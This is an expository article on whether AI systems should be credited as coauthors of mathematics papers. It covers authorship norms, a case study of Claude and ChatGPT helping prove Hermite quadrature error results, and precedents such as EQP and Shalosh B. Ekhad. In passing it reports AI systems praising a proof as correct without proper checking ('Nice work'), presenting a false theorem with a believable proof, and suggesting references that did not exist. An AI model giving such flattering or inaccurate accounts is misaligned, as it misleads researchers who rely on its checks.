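# Should AI Be a Coauthor of Mathematics Papers? Authorship, Software and the "AI Research Assistant" Acknowledgment

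## What being an author of a mathematics paper means

A mathematics paper names its authors at the top, in a list called the byline. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now contribute ideas, calculations and sometimes whole proofs, and mathematicians disagree about how a paper should record that help. Some would include the model in the byline, while others would thank it at the end of the paper or cite it as software. The choice depends on what a name in the byline means to readers, and it means several things at once.

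One part of authorship is credit. The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines* (2005, last revised in 2022) give two reasons for attributing work correctly. Credit encourages creative work, because a mathematician's career may depend on recognition, and it lets the community know when, where and sometimes how an idea entered mathematics. Both reasons normally lead to naming the same person. When an idea comes from a machine, only the second reason applies, because the machine has no career to reward but the idea's origin is still worth recording.

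Readers also use the byline to learn who is responsible for the paper. The same guidelines oblige mathematicians to correct or withdraw erroneous work in a timely way. Under the European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025), all named authors should accept joint responsibility for the manuscript and the published paper, and an author who publishes joint research without the coauthors' consent commits misconduct. Authorship under this code therefore requires a person's agreement. The same is true under the American guidelines, because a paper's authors must offer a place on the byline to everyone who contributed significantly, and a contributor can refuse.

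Hardly any rules on authorship require authors to understand their own argument. Neither society's code has such a clause, and the European Science Foundation's *Authorship Guidelines* (2025), which describe authorship as signifying "intellectual contribution, responsibility, and accountability", do not include understanding in that list. Such a requirement would once have seemed odd, since people who find a proof normally come to understand it along the way. But readers rely on that understanding, and a referee who gets stuck on a step expects at least one author to be able to explain it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, comes closer to requiring it. Its list of the field's values includes that specific authors take credit for results and assume responsibility for their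 correctness, and that mathematics produces understanding and judgment as well as theorems. However, it treats understanding as belonging to communities of mathematicians and does not require it of each author.

### Few names, in alphabetical order

Mathematicians mostly work alone or in small groups. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, looked at papers with two or more authors from 2007 to 2011 and found an average of 2.4 authors in mathematics, against 18.8 in particle physics. Bylines have been getting longer. In category theory, the average rose from 1.20 authors per paper in 1960 to 1.96 in 2024, according to *Mapping Category Theory* (2026). Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, sampled 401 author profiles from MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of publications,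 and found an average of 8.54 different coauthors per person, compared with 2.94 in a 2005 survey. The median was only three, because a few people with many coauthors raised the average.

The order of the names on a mathematics paper does not show who did what. *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), a short American Mathematical Society statement written partly for other disciplines, explains that joint research in most areas of mathematics is a sharing of ideas that nobody can divide up afterwards, because the ideas grow out of discussions among all the partners. Mathematicians therefore traditionally list authors alphabetically and have no general notion of a "first author", the position that marks the main contributor in many other sciences.

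How consistently mathematicians list authors alphabetically depends on where one draws the boundary of mathematics. An earlier version of the statement, the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2004), put the alphabetical share at over 90% of joint papers in pure mathematics. The 2015 version gives almost 60% for joint papers in mathematics as a whole. Waltman found alphabetical order in 83.3% of papers in journals classed as mathematics and 63.4% in applied mathematics. Some of these orderings are coincidental, since *n* names in random order are alphabetical with probability 1/*n*!, which is one half for two authors and one sixth for three. After correcting for such coincidences, Waltman estimated that 73.3% of the mathematics papers were alphabetical on purpose. The intentional share for science as a whole was under 4% in 2011.

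This kind of byline can't show how much each person contributed. Fields with long, ordered bylines can put a minor contributor somewhere in the middle, but in mathematics a collaborator who supplied one lemma is listed the same way as one who supplied the main idea. In its 2004 statement, the society even told outsiders that joint work almost always involves "a small number of researchers contributing equally". It dropped that sentence from the 2015 version, but a reader who sees two names on a paper will probably still assume two equal partners. Listing a language model as an author would therefore imply that it made a fairly large contribution, even if the human authors didn't mean to suggest that.

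### What earns a place

Both societies' codes require every listed author to have contributed significantly, and entitle everyone who did so to be listed. Neither code defines "significantly". Some physics collaborations have been much more exact. The mathematician Michael Harris recounts in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that in 1994 the team running the DØ detector at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, required authors to put in twelve hours a week. Mathematics has no such threshold, and hours worked would be a poor basis for one.

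*When does Alice deserve to be a co-author?* (Gasarch, 2008) describes eight situations that the computer scientist William Gasarch had come across, and records how authorship was decided rather than how it should have been. In one, Alice spent two minutes on Bob's problem and made the one observation that solved it, and she became a coauthor. In another, Bob had a fifty-page paper that covered every case but one, and Alice did the last case, which was easy. She did not become a coauthor. In a third, she became a coauthor after proofreading a paper, finding a subtle flaw and repairing it with a clever argument. Gasarch had twice seen Alice pose a problem, make some obvious remarks about it, and later do some proofreading on the solution that others found. She became a coauthor in one of those two cases.

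The proof of the four-color theorem illustrates the line between authorship and other help, because two helpers fell on opposite sides of it. Under the theorem, four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in every map, and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample. A graduate student, John Koch, helped with the programs as a thesis project. He devised what Wilson, in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, calls an elegant and highly efficient method for testing one class of arrangements, and Appel extended it to larger ones. Appel's 13-year-old daughter, Laurel, checked 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typos. She corrected nearly all of them herself.

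When the proof appeared in 1977, Koch was an author of the second part, which dealt with the computer work, but not of the first. Laurel Appel was not an author of either part, though *Kenneth and Laurel Appel, In Memoriam* (2013) quotes a historian's judgment that the families' checking, hers above all, was crucial in persuading Haken to announce the result. The deciding difference seems to be that Koch contributed a mathematical method that the proof used, whereas she checked other people's mathematics. Gasarch's proofreader belongs with Koch because the repair needed a new idea.

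Custom overrides this principle in both directions. The English mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood, who wrote some 100 papers together according to Columbia University's *How to Collaborate*, drew up four "axioms" for their partnership. Under the fourth, it made no difference if one of them had contributed nothing to a paper that carried both names. Under the third, it was preferable that they not both think about the same detail, which does not fit well with the idea that every author has gone over the whole paper. Their friend Harald Bohr, whose account appears in the University of St Andrews' *Quotations Harald Bohr*, recalled that they amused themselves by writing these axioms, so one should not take them as strict rules. In the other direction, a thesis adviser in mathematics traditionally is not listed as an author of the student's thesis paper, even after doing enough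 to earn coauthorship in any other field. Noah Snyder, describing this tradition in a 2022 comment on the discussion thread *Asking advisor to become co-author*, called mathematics "very much an outlier on this point".

So bylines record who did the work less accurately than the codes imply. Human bylines don't consistently reflect how much work each person did, but anyone who argues that a model must be an author because it did the work, or cannot be one because it did too little, assumes that they do.

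### Citations and acknowledgments

A paper credits help that falls short of authorship with a citation or an acknowledgment. A citation points to a source that exists apart from the paper, usually one the reader can look up, such as an earlier theorem, a book or a software package. The person cited need not know about the citation and has no say in it. The American Mathematical Society asks that this kind of credit extend to unpublished material, websites and results announced but not yet written up. An acknowledgment thanks a person or body for help with this particular paper, such as a useful conversation, a careful reading or a grant. People or bodies who are cited or thanked are not responsible for the paper's mistakes.

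Acknowledgments matter a good deal in mathematics because the byline doesn't show degrees of contribution. One anonymous reader of Gasarch's post commented that pure mathematicians write very specific acknowledgments, which include some contributions that would earn coauthorship in other fields.

A programmer's contribution is easy to overlook, however. In 1955 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam reported one of the first experiments done on an electronic computer, a simulation of vibrating masses joined by springs. Mary Tsingou had programmed it, and they thanked her in a footnote, reproduced in *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022), "for efficient coding of the problems" and for running the computations. The work became famous as the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam problem. Half a century later, Dauxois (2008), in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady*,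 called for adding Tsingou's name. Dauxois argues that programming that machine took real originality and that it was common at the time to make programmers coauthors. *Dispersive Fractalization in Linear and Nonlinear Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou Lattices* (2020) says that Tsingou would also have been a coauthor under more recent conventions.

### Four technical terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns the statistical patterns of language and how to answer requests in ordinary words. Developers can also train models on formal proofs, which a computer can check for correctness without human help; the Leiden Declaration gives this as the reason mathematics attracts the AI industry. An LLM can write a proof in the style of a journal article whether or not the proof is correct.

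A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or Maple, manipulates formulas using procedures its programmers wrote. It will factor a polynomial or work out an exact integral when the user asks. People usually put MATLAB in the same group, although it works mainly with numbers. By Dauxois's count, 15 lines of MATLAB code can now reproduce the results Tsingou's program gave in 1955.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, checks every step of a proof that someone has written in a formal language, whose rules are so exact that checking requires no judgment. Such a proof is usually far longer than the journal version.

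Formal verification means checking a proof by computer, so that its correctness does not depend on a human reader. Georges Gonthier did this for the four-color theorem in 2004, using Coq to check some sixty thousand lines. As the Leiden Declaration points out, the definitions in the computer have to match what mathematicians mean by the same words, or the verified proof will be of the wrong statement. When the definitions match, verification gives readers an assurance of correctness that they used to get mainly from authors and referees.

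### Why the question became pressing

Everyone in Gasarch's 2008 list was human. In a later set of such puzzles, *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships*, Alice, Bob and Carol solve an open problem with an AI that does all the hard work and writes a very readable proof. By late 2026, AI systems had found proofs of famous open problems. In May of that year, *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reported that the technical paper on one of them, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, listed a single author, the company OpenAI. When people found the proofs, whoever deserved the credit could generally also answer for the result and explain it. When a model finds the proof, the mathematicians who answer for it may not have discovered it, and may have had to learn from the machine's text why it is true.

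## The proposal for an "AI research assistant" acknowledgment

A mathematician may feel that a language model did more than a software package does but still not want to call it an author. One option is to thank the model in the acknowledgments and describe its contribution in detail. Tan Bui-Thanh, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who works on computational engineering, proposed this in *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) after proving several theorems with the help of Claude and ChatGPT. The proposal is two sentences near the end of the paper. Most of the rest records how the theorems came about, including the wrong answers he got.

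He drafted the paper for a mathematics magazine and then had Claude adapt it for an issue of *Computing in Science & Engineering* about disputed uses of AI. The IEEE Computer Society's call for papers, *Controversies on the Usage of AI/ML for Science and Engineering*, encouraged authors to suggest ways of resolving such disputes. That may be why the paper, a case study in numerical integration, ends with a suggestion about crediting AI.

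### The mathematical problem

Quadrature approximates an integral, the area under a curve, from a few facts about the curve. The trapezoidal rule uses only the curve's height at each end and replaces the curve with a straight line between those two points. Hermite quadrature also matches derivatives, integrating the polynomial that agrees with the function and its first *n* − 1 derivatives at both ends. The case *n* = 1 is the trapezoidal rule, and *n* = 2 uses heights and slopes.

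The extra information can help a lot. *From an Elementary Proof of Error Representation for Hermite Quadrature* (Bui-Thanh, Villatoro and Krishnanunni, 2026), the companion paper with the full proofs, gives the example of the area under *x*² sin *x* between 0 and π, which is about 5.87. The trapezoidal rule gives zero, because the curve has height zero at both ends. Hermite quadrature with *n* = 2 gives about 8.12, an error of about 2.25.

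In practice nobody knows the true area, so users want a formula that bounds the error. The classical formula uses the 2*n*-th derivative of the function, which some functions don't have. For example, |*x*|^(3/2) has a first derivative everywhere between −1 and 1, but its second derivative is infinite at zero, so the classical formula doesn't apply even for *n* = 1. Bui-Thanh wanted a formula that needed only the *n*-th derivative.

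His method came from Cruz-Uribe and Neugebauer (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of Error Estimates for the Trapezoidal Rule*, who used what he calls reverse integration by parts. Ordinary integration by parts applies to a product of two functions, and moves a derivative from one to the other. Here there is only one function, *f*, so one writes it as *f* times 1 and integrates the 1. The result is *x* + *c*, where *c* can be any number, because a constant disappears on differentiation. On the interval from 0 to 1 this gives:

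∫ f(x) dx = (1 + c) f(1) − c f(0) − ∫ (x + c) f′(x) dx

Doing the same to the last integral brings in a second free constant, *d*:

∫ f(x) dx = (1 + c) f(1) − c f(0) − [½(1 + c)² + d] f′(1) + [½c² + d] f′(0) + ∫ [½(x + c)² + d] f″(x) dx

Everything outside the final integral is a height or a slope at one of the ends. Hermite quadrature with *n* = 2 uses the same four quantities:

½ f(0) + ½ f(1) + (1/12) f′(0) − (1/12) f′(1)

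One can therefore choose the constants so that the two expressions agree. The heights require *c* = −½, and the slopes then require *d* = −1/24. Whatever is left over must be the error of the rule:

error = ∫ K(x) f″(x) dx, where K(x) = ½(x − ½)² − 1/24

The function *K* is called the kernel. This formula uses the second derivative, while the classical one uses the fourth. If the second derivative never exceeds *M* in absolute value, the error is at most *M*√3/54, or about 0.032*M*.

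The new formula has weaker requirements than the classical one, but it doesn't always give a better bound. *On the Error of Hermite Quadrature* (Villatoro, Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh, 2026), the draft written before any use of AI, compares the two on four functions with *n* = 2. For *e*^(−*x*) cos 8*x*, whose true error was 0.56, the new bound was 2.02 and the classical bound was 5.16. For log(1 + *x*) sin *x*, the classical bound was far better, at 0.0055 compared with 0.064 for the new one.

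For larger *n*, repeating the integration *n* times produces *n* free constants but 2*n* terms at the ends to match. In the case above, the four conditions happened to be compatible even though there were only two constants. The general problem was to prove that the conditions are always compatible and, if possible, to find formulas for the constants.

### Who did what

Bui-Thanh came up with the question and the method himself. He came across the 2003 article while preparing a book chapter, saw that repeating the trick might work for Hermite quadrature, and wrote the idea down without doing the mathematics. He then assigned it as a summer internship project. Giancarlo Villatoro and C. G. Krishnanunni, whom he calls his students, spent about ten weeks on it and solved *n* = 2 and *n* = 3 without AI. They found the general case "very messy" and left it out. Their draft mentions MATLAB and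 SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as ways to compute one of the integrals, so they may have used software even though they did not use AI.

In mid-December 2025, Bui-Thanh had to review the draft at a busy time and tried using Claude and ChatGPT to speed up the review. He doesn't specify which system did what because he considered it irrelevant.

He began by asking for checks. The draft contained a formula for the result of integrating *n* times, and one of the systems tested it on *n* = 3 and found that it was wrong. The draft had numbered the constants in one order in the end terms and in the opposite order in the remaining integral, which makes no difference for *n* = 2, where there is only one such constant. The students' own solution for *n* = 3 numbered them consistently and was unaffected. The system's corrected formula was also wrong, because it left out factorials. Bui-Thanh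 noticed this, asked the other system and got the right formula.

The systems' contribution to Lemma 1 was more creative. By this lemma, two combinations of end terms agree for every function only if their coefficients agree one by one. Proving it requires a test function for each coefficient, with one chosen derivative equal to 1 at one end and all the other relevant values equal to 0 at both ends. Bui-Thanh could do this for *n* = 1, using a smooth function φ that equals 1 near the left end, *a*, and 0 near the right end, *b*, but he thought about the general case for some time without success. One of the systems completed the proof by multiplying φ by (*x* − *a*)^*j*/*j*!, which picks out the *j*-th derivative. He called the construction simple in hindsight and wondered whether it had appeared in the system's training data. A person who suggested it would have much the same claim to coauthorship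 as Gasarch's Alice had for her two-minute observation.

Next, Bui-Thanh guessed from the simplest case that once the coefficients match at one end, they automatically match at the other. He calls this the redundancy theorem. He asked the system for a proof, but its first attempt assumed that the coefficients were symmetric, which was essentially what he wanted to prove. When he objected, it assumed instead that the kernel was symmetric, which was no better justified. He then told it to combine the new error formula with the Hermite rule itself, and the third attempt worked.

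The successful proof relies on the fact that Hermite quadrature is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2*n* − 1, so the rule and the new formula must give the same answer for these polynomials. If the coefficients at *a* match, those terms cancel, leaving the mismatches at *b* on one side and an integral containing the *n*-th derivative on the other. For a polynomial of degree below *n*, that derivative is zero, so the integral vanishes, and testing enough such polynomials shows that every mismatch is zero too. The printed version of this last step in the companion paper contains an error. It uses powers of (*x* − *a*) to isolate the mismatches one at a time, but it should use powers of (*x* − *b*) because the mismatches are at *b*. The theorem is still true and the error is easy to fix, but the checking missed it.

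Finally, Bui-Thanh wanted explicit formulas for the constants. When he asked for all of them at once, the answer was that they did not appear to have a simple form. He got further by asking for one at a time. The first, in the paper's notation, was

δₙ₋₂ = −(b − a)² / (8(2n − 1))

which gives the −1/24 found above when *n* = 2 and the interval runs from 0 to 1. The system's formula for the next constant was wrong. He discovered this by asking it to compare the formula with the cases they had already solved, and after he pointed to a suspicious intermediate result it produced a correct one. The derivation of the third constant was, by his own account, beyond his patience, time budget and analytical skill, so he seems to have relied on its agreement with known cases. The formula is correct. Still, he advises readers to work through every derivation themselves, and here he apparently did not.

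### An unrequested remark

The students' bound used the largest size of the second derivative. Bui-Thanh asked one of the systems for a tight bound under the same assumption, for *n* = 2, and it arrived at the students' bound. In its working, however, the system also wrote, without being asked, "Interesting! The kernel integrates to zero."

He used this by subtracting a constant from *f*″, which doesn't change the integral of *K* times *f*″ when the integral of *K* is zero. The constant that makes the remainder smallest is the number halfway between the highest and lowest values of *f*″. The bound then depends on how much the second derivative varies over the interval rather than on how large it is. The table gives three of the five functions on which Bui-Thanh compared the two bounds, all on the interval from 0 to 1.

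| Function | Students' bound | Improved bound | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ | 0.192 | 0.0962 | 2.0 times |
| *e*^*x* | 0.0872 | 0.0276 | 3.2 times |
| sin(2π*x*) | 1.27 | 1.27 | none |

The bound doesn't improve for the sine function because its second derivative ranges equally far above and below zero, so the best constant to subtract is zero. Even the improved bounds can be loose. For *x*³, the rule gives the exact area, so the true error is zero.

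It is hard to say whose result this is. The system's output included a fact that Bui-Thanh had not noticed, but drew nothing from it. Bui-Thanh knew from experience in numerical analysis how such a fact could be used. Two human collaborators would not normally try to decide which of them the result belonged to.

### The errors, and how far they still matter

Some of the mistakes Bui-Thanh caught were harder to see than missing factorials. When he asked one system to check a proof by his students, it replied that the proof was rigorous and correct and added "Nice work". The praise made him suspicious, so he asked for a check of every algebraic step, which proved useful. Another time he got a bound that looked perfect because of an unstated assumption that the second derivative was constant.

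He also received a general theorem, with a believable proof, stating that the coefficients at the two ends are always equal up to sign. The case *n* = 1 refutes it, because the coefficients are then *b* + *c* and −(*a* + *c*), which are equal for only one value of *c*, although *c* can be any number. In a separate project, some of the references an AI system suggested did not exist.

Bui-Thanh concluded from this that AI is a "highly capable but unreliable research assistant" and that it cannot do mathematics, "at least not reliably". He thought it could not be trusted to judge whether a proof was valid, come up with research questions or tell whether a result was interesting. Still, he estimated that it had reduced what might have been months of work to weeks.

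The verdict on reliability is now out of date. Bui-Thanh tested systems from late 2025, which he lists among the limitations of his study. Some of the published evidence he cites is much older, including a 2021 paper in which GPT-3 models solved 3 to 7 percent of a set of competition problems, and a 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Within a year of his experiment, AI systems had proved famous open problems. Opinion in his own field was already changing when he posted the paper. In the talk *Using AI Agents Effectively for Computational Science*, Zhang (2026), a numerical analyst at Purdue University, describes being in "denial mode" until January 2026 and then going "from Denial to Acceptance" after trying Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Zhang dated the experiences in the talk to March and April because the tools were changing so fast.

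### How new the results were

Bui-Thanh's abstract presents the work as a discovery of "novel error representations and bounds", but much of it was already in print. In *A Note on the Perturbed Trapezoid Inequality*, Cheng and Sun (2002) proved the improved bound for *n* = 2, with the same constant written differently, and showed that no smaller constant works. They also gave the same kernel.

In *On Perturbed Trapezoid Inequalities*, Mercer (2006) derived an error formula for every *n* that involves only the *n*-th derivative. Its kernel is a multiple of a Legendre polynomial, one of a standard family with a well-known explicit formula. Mercer also stated the principle behind the improved bound, citing a 2005 article, and did the *n* = 2 case by integrating the 1, much as the students did.

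Neither the case study nor the companion paper cites either of these articles. Bui-Thanh and colleagues recognised the Legendre polynomials and call this part of their work a rediscovery. But their claim to express the *n* = 2 error in terms of the second derivative "for the first time in the literature" is incorrect. Expanding the Legendre polynomial also gives explicit formulas for all the constants, so the laborious search for them one at a time was unnecessary. The route to the result, which matches coefficients for general *n* and relies on the redundancy theorem, may be new.

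The humans were at least as responsible for this oversight as the machines. Bui-Thanh had not asked either system to search the literature for this project because he and his students had already reviewed it, though he later thought that asking could have saved time. Yet his summary of that stage lists "comprehensive literature coverage" as an AI success. A contribution record written by the person who did the work can evidently be wrong about what the AI did.

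### The argument about credit

Bui-Thanh notes that mathematicians cite Mathematica, MATLAB and Maple but don't make them coauthors. He thinks this is because the programs are deterministic tools that carry out known procedures. Language models seem different to him because they suggest strategies, try unexpected directions in a proof and sometimes surprise experts, and he finds it hard to say whether they are tools or collaborators.

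He then asks why an AI system that does the same job as a supervised human research assistant shouldn't also get credit, "as long as new knowledge or findings have been developed". From the point of view of advancing knowledge, he doubts that it should matter whether a human worked with another human or a machine.

His own example fits the condition about new knowledge poorly, because so much of the mathematics was already known. The condition is also a strange one for crediting help. An assistant who spends months on a result that turns out to be old has still assisted, and a reader may want to know which parts of the paper the assistant supplied.

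A bigger difficulty is that the comparison with human assistants also supports making the model a coauthor, which he does not want. Human assistants who contribute significantly to a mathematics paper are entitled to authorship, and his two students became authors of the companion paper. A person who had contributed the test functions and the redundancy proof would probably have become an author too. If the model should get what a human assistant gets, it should be an author, unless something other than the size of its contribution rules it out.

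Bui-Thanh acknowledges four counterarguments that might do so:

- AI has no intent, understanding or responsibility.
- It cannot defend its contributions or verify that they are correct.
- Coauthorship implies accountability, which AI cannot bear.
- There are practical problems with copyright and legal responsibility.

He gives each of these objections one line, and neither answers them nor says which he finds decisive. The objection that AI cannot verify its work is about ability, and it was truer of the systems he used than of those available by the end of 2026. The objections about accountability and legal responsibility don't weaken as models improve, because getting better at finding proofs does not make a model answerable for a paper.

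He tentatively suggests a new category, "'AI Research Assistant' in acknowledgments, with detailed specification of contributions". He expects this to preserve transparency without making the model a full coauthor. The objections about accountability don't apply to an acknowledgment, because thanking someone doesn't make them answerable for a paper. He doesn't say how detailed the specification should be, or whether it should cover help with the writing as well as the mathematics.

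The word "assistant" also implies that a person chooses the problem, directs the work and checks the results. This describes his project well but would poorly describe one in which someone gave a model an open problem and received a finished proof.

### Who appears where

Bui-Thanh used the new label in his own paper, which names him as sole author. In the acknowledgments, he first thanks Villatoro and Krishnanunni for their initial work without AI, then recognises "the contributions of Claude (Anthropic) and ChatGPT (OpenAI) as AI research assistants". He adds that he verified all the final results of the collaboration. He lists what the systems did at length in the body of the paper rather than in the acknowledgments. In a footnote, he explains that Claude reorganised his draft and rewrote the abstract and introduction on his instructions, and that he reviewed every sentence it drafted.

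Seven months later, *Positive weight Hermite and Legendre quadrature rules* (2026), a paper on a related topic, itemised the uses of AI in the entry itself, a short section headed "Artificial Intelligence" after the acknowledgments. The author reports using Claude to write code, manage the computations across several systems, search the literature, compile the references, write much of an appendix, prepare files for an online archive and find typos. The author does not thank Claude or call it an assistant, but the section is closer to a "detailed specification of contributions" than the entry in the paper that proposed one.

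The posted version of the companion paper, which contains the theorems and their full proofs, doesn't mention AI. It includes the test functions for Lemma 1, the redundancy theorem and the formulas for the constants, all of which the case study attributes at least partly to AI. But it has no acknowledgments section and doesn't cite the case study, so someone who reads only this paper wouldn't know that Claude and ChatGPT were involved. The students, whom the case study only thanks, are authors here. The authors are listed as Tan Bui-Thanh, Giancarlo Villatoro and C. G. Krishnanunni, which is not alphabetical. The earlier draft listed Villatoro first and Bui-Thanh last.

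## Why Mathematica, MATLAB and Maple are not coauthors

Bui-Thanh bases his proposal on a distinction between algebra systems, which he describes as deterministic tools that run known procedures, and language models, which he says suggest strategies and sometimes surprise people. Liu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describing the computer-assisted proofs of the twentieth century as more or less brute-force searches by deterministic programs, in which the computer "did not propose new ideas".

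These descriptions combine properties that don't always occur together. For example, a program that follows a textbook procedure can be random, and a deterministic program can surprise the person who wrote it. People also tend to assume that algebra systems are reliable and that the user has to set up the problem. One way to find out which of these properties keeps software off the byline is to look for programs that lack it and see whether anyone listed them as authors.

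### Randomness

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Many standard algorithms are not deterministic. One example is the Miller–Rabin test, which nobody lists as an author. It checks whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and using each one to look for evidence that the large number is not prime. If the large number is not prime, each pick shows this with a probability of at least 3/4, so the chance that 20 picks all fail to show it is at most 1/4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Two runs on the same number use different picks and could in principle disagree.

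Users can also make a language model much less random. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word before selecting one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI* (Carbone, 2025) recommends a temperature of about 0.9 for exploring conjectures and 0.1 or 0.2 for more deterministic output. If randomness made a model a potential coauthor, lowering the temperature would make the same model a tool again.

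### A program that surprised its programmer

In 1996 a computer program settled a question about Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", that had been open since the 1930s. Write *x* + *y* for "*x* or *y*" and n(*x*) for "not *x*". Herbert Robbins had asked whether the usual rules for reordering and regrouping sums, together with one more equation, are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra:

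n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski was among those who tried and failed to answer this question. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved a series of lemmas that reduced the problem to showing that every system obeying these rules contains two elements *C* and *D* for which n(*C* + *D*) = n(*C*). McCune sets out the lemmas in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*.

William McCune, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, had written a program called EQP that combines equations to derive new ones. He started it on the problem on October 2, 1996, and it produced a proof eight days later. McCune said he was "amazed", according to a New York Times story copied in *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post. He had written the rules EQP followed, so he knew the procedure in every detail, but he didn't know where it would lead.

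McCune's (1996) web page, *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, states that the program EQP proved the theorem "automatically", but McCune was the only author of the journal article. Other specialists also described the work as his. TPTP's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, a page from a library of test problems for such programs, credits McCune "using" EQP, and Veroff (2002), in *Robbins Algebra*, calls it "Bill's proof". Computers had proved other conjectures earlier, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* objects to the newspaper's statement that those conjectures were easy.

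In 1996, then, a program could surprise an expert and still not be named as an author. But McCune had written the program as well as run it, so it was easy to treat the proof as his. A mathematician who gives Claude a problem usually had no part in building it. The precedent supports leaving the software off the byline, but it doesn't show that whoever typed in the problem should get the credit. If anything, it suggests crediting the people who made the model.

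### What a known procedure delivers

Algebra systems include a method that fits Bui-Thanh's description better than EQP does. The method, which Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger published in 1990, proves formulas for sums of binomial coefficients. The binomial coefficient C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* objects from *n*.

A simple example is the fact that C(*n*,0) + C(*n*,1) + … + C(*n*,*n*) = 2ⁿ. Dividing by 2ⁿ turns this into the claim that the terms F(*n*,*k*) = C(*n*,*k*)/2ⁿ add up to 1 for every *n*. Given F, the method returns one fraction, called a certificate:

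R(n,k) = −k / (2(n + 1 − k))

Multiplying the certificate by F gives a new function, G(*n*,*k*) = R(*n*,*k*) F(*n*,*k*), which should satisfy

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

When *n* = 2 and *k* = 1, the left side is 3/8 − 1/2 = −1/8, and the right side is G(2,2) − G(2,1) = −1/4 + 1/8 = −1/8. In general, G(*n*,*k*) simplifies to −C(*n*,*k*−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹, and the equation becomes Pascal's rule, C(*n*+1,*k*) = C(*n*,*k*) + C(*n*,*k*−1).

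The last step is to sum the equation over all *k* from 0 to *n* + 1. On the right, the intermediate values of G cancel, leaving G(*n*,*n*+2) − G(*n*,0), and both terms are zero. The sum of the F terms is therefore the same for *n* + 1 as for *n*. It is 1 when *n* = 0, so it is 1 for every *n*, which proves the formula.

The program does the hard part by finding R, and the reader can check the result without trusting the program. For this sum there are easier proofs, but the same method proves much less obvious formulas, such as one that A. C. Dixon proved in the early twentieth century:

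Σ (−1)ᵏ C(2n, n+k)³ = (3n)!/(n!)³, summed over k from −n to n

In *Joe Gallian's Interview with Doron Zeilberger* (Gallian 2007), Zeilberger said that every formula of this kind used to need its own proof, and that even a new proof of an old one was publishable. Computers can now prove these formulas routinely, and he compared submitting one to submitting the "theorem" that ten plus five equals three times five. Once the procedure is known, individual results bring little credit to anyone, and the recognition goes to the people who invented the procedure. Wilf and Zeilberger won the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize for it in 1998.

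Whether a language model runs a "known procedure" depends on what the phrase means. At the lowest level it does, because it multiplies and adds numbers according to exact rules. Liu remarks that a person with enough time could in principle have done what the older programs did, but this is equally true of a language model's arithmetic. Yet nobody has an explanation, like the cancellation above, of why those steps should lead to a proof. EQP falls in between, because each of its deductions followed an understood rule but nothing guaranteed that the search would succeed.

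### Shalosh B. Ekhad

Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, is the main exception to the custom of leaving computers off bylines. Since the late 1980s he has listed his computer as a coauthor under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after his AT&T 3B1. He has replaced the machine many times but kept the name, because he identifies Ekhad with the software. He told Quanta Magazine (*In Computers We Trust?*, 2013) that he does this "to make a statement that computers should get credit where credit is due". In the interview with Gallian he complained that mathematicians often omit or understate a computer's crucial contribution.

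Journals accepted this. In *Shalosh B. Ekhad*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2019) found 24 of Ekhad's articles in the Web of Science, a large citation database, ten of them under Ekhad's name alone. One of these solo papers, *A very short proof of Dixon's theorem*, appeared in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* in 1990 and concerned a sum of the kind the certificate method handles. Another appeared in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* in 1989. George Andrews, Ken Ono and other human mathematicians have coauthored papers with Ekhad. The *Doron Zeilberger* page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has a note distinguishing him from Ekhad and lists a joint journal paper from as late as 2024.

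Hu and colleagues conclude that Ekhad is a pseudonym for Zeilberger, and anyone in the field who saw the name knew whom to contact about a mistake, so Ekhad's bylines should not be read as a ruling by the journals that a computer can be an author. Zeilberger also exaggerates his views on purpose. When Gallian asked about his faith that computers would make traditional mathematics obsolete, Zeilberger laughed and said that people who know him well don't take him too seriously, and that anyone who wants half of something has to claim the whole.

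Zeilberger also doesn't always apply his own rule. In 2011 he, Christoph Koutschan and Manuel Kauers proved a conjecture about totally symmetric plane partitions, which are highly symmetrical ways of stacking cubes in a corner. *A solution that counts* (2011), a news report, described the problem as "solved by a computer" after the researchers had put the formula into a suitable form, and noted that the proof needed vast computing resources. The paper lists only the three humans as authors. *Doron Zeilberger's Articles* lists Ekhad as a coauthor of a 2020 paper about two integrals, but not of another paper from that year with "experimental mathematics", his term for computer-led research, in the title.

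Ekhad's programs are mostly Zeilberger's own code, written in Maple. Maple does much of the algebra, but it isn't an author of Ekhad's papers. So even Zeilberger, the mathematician who has done most to put computers on bylines, treats the commercial package as a tool.

### Who sets up the problem

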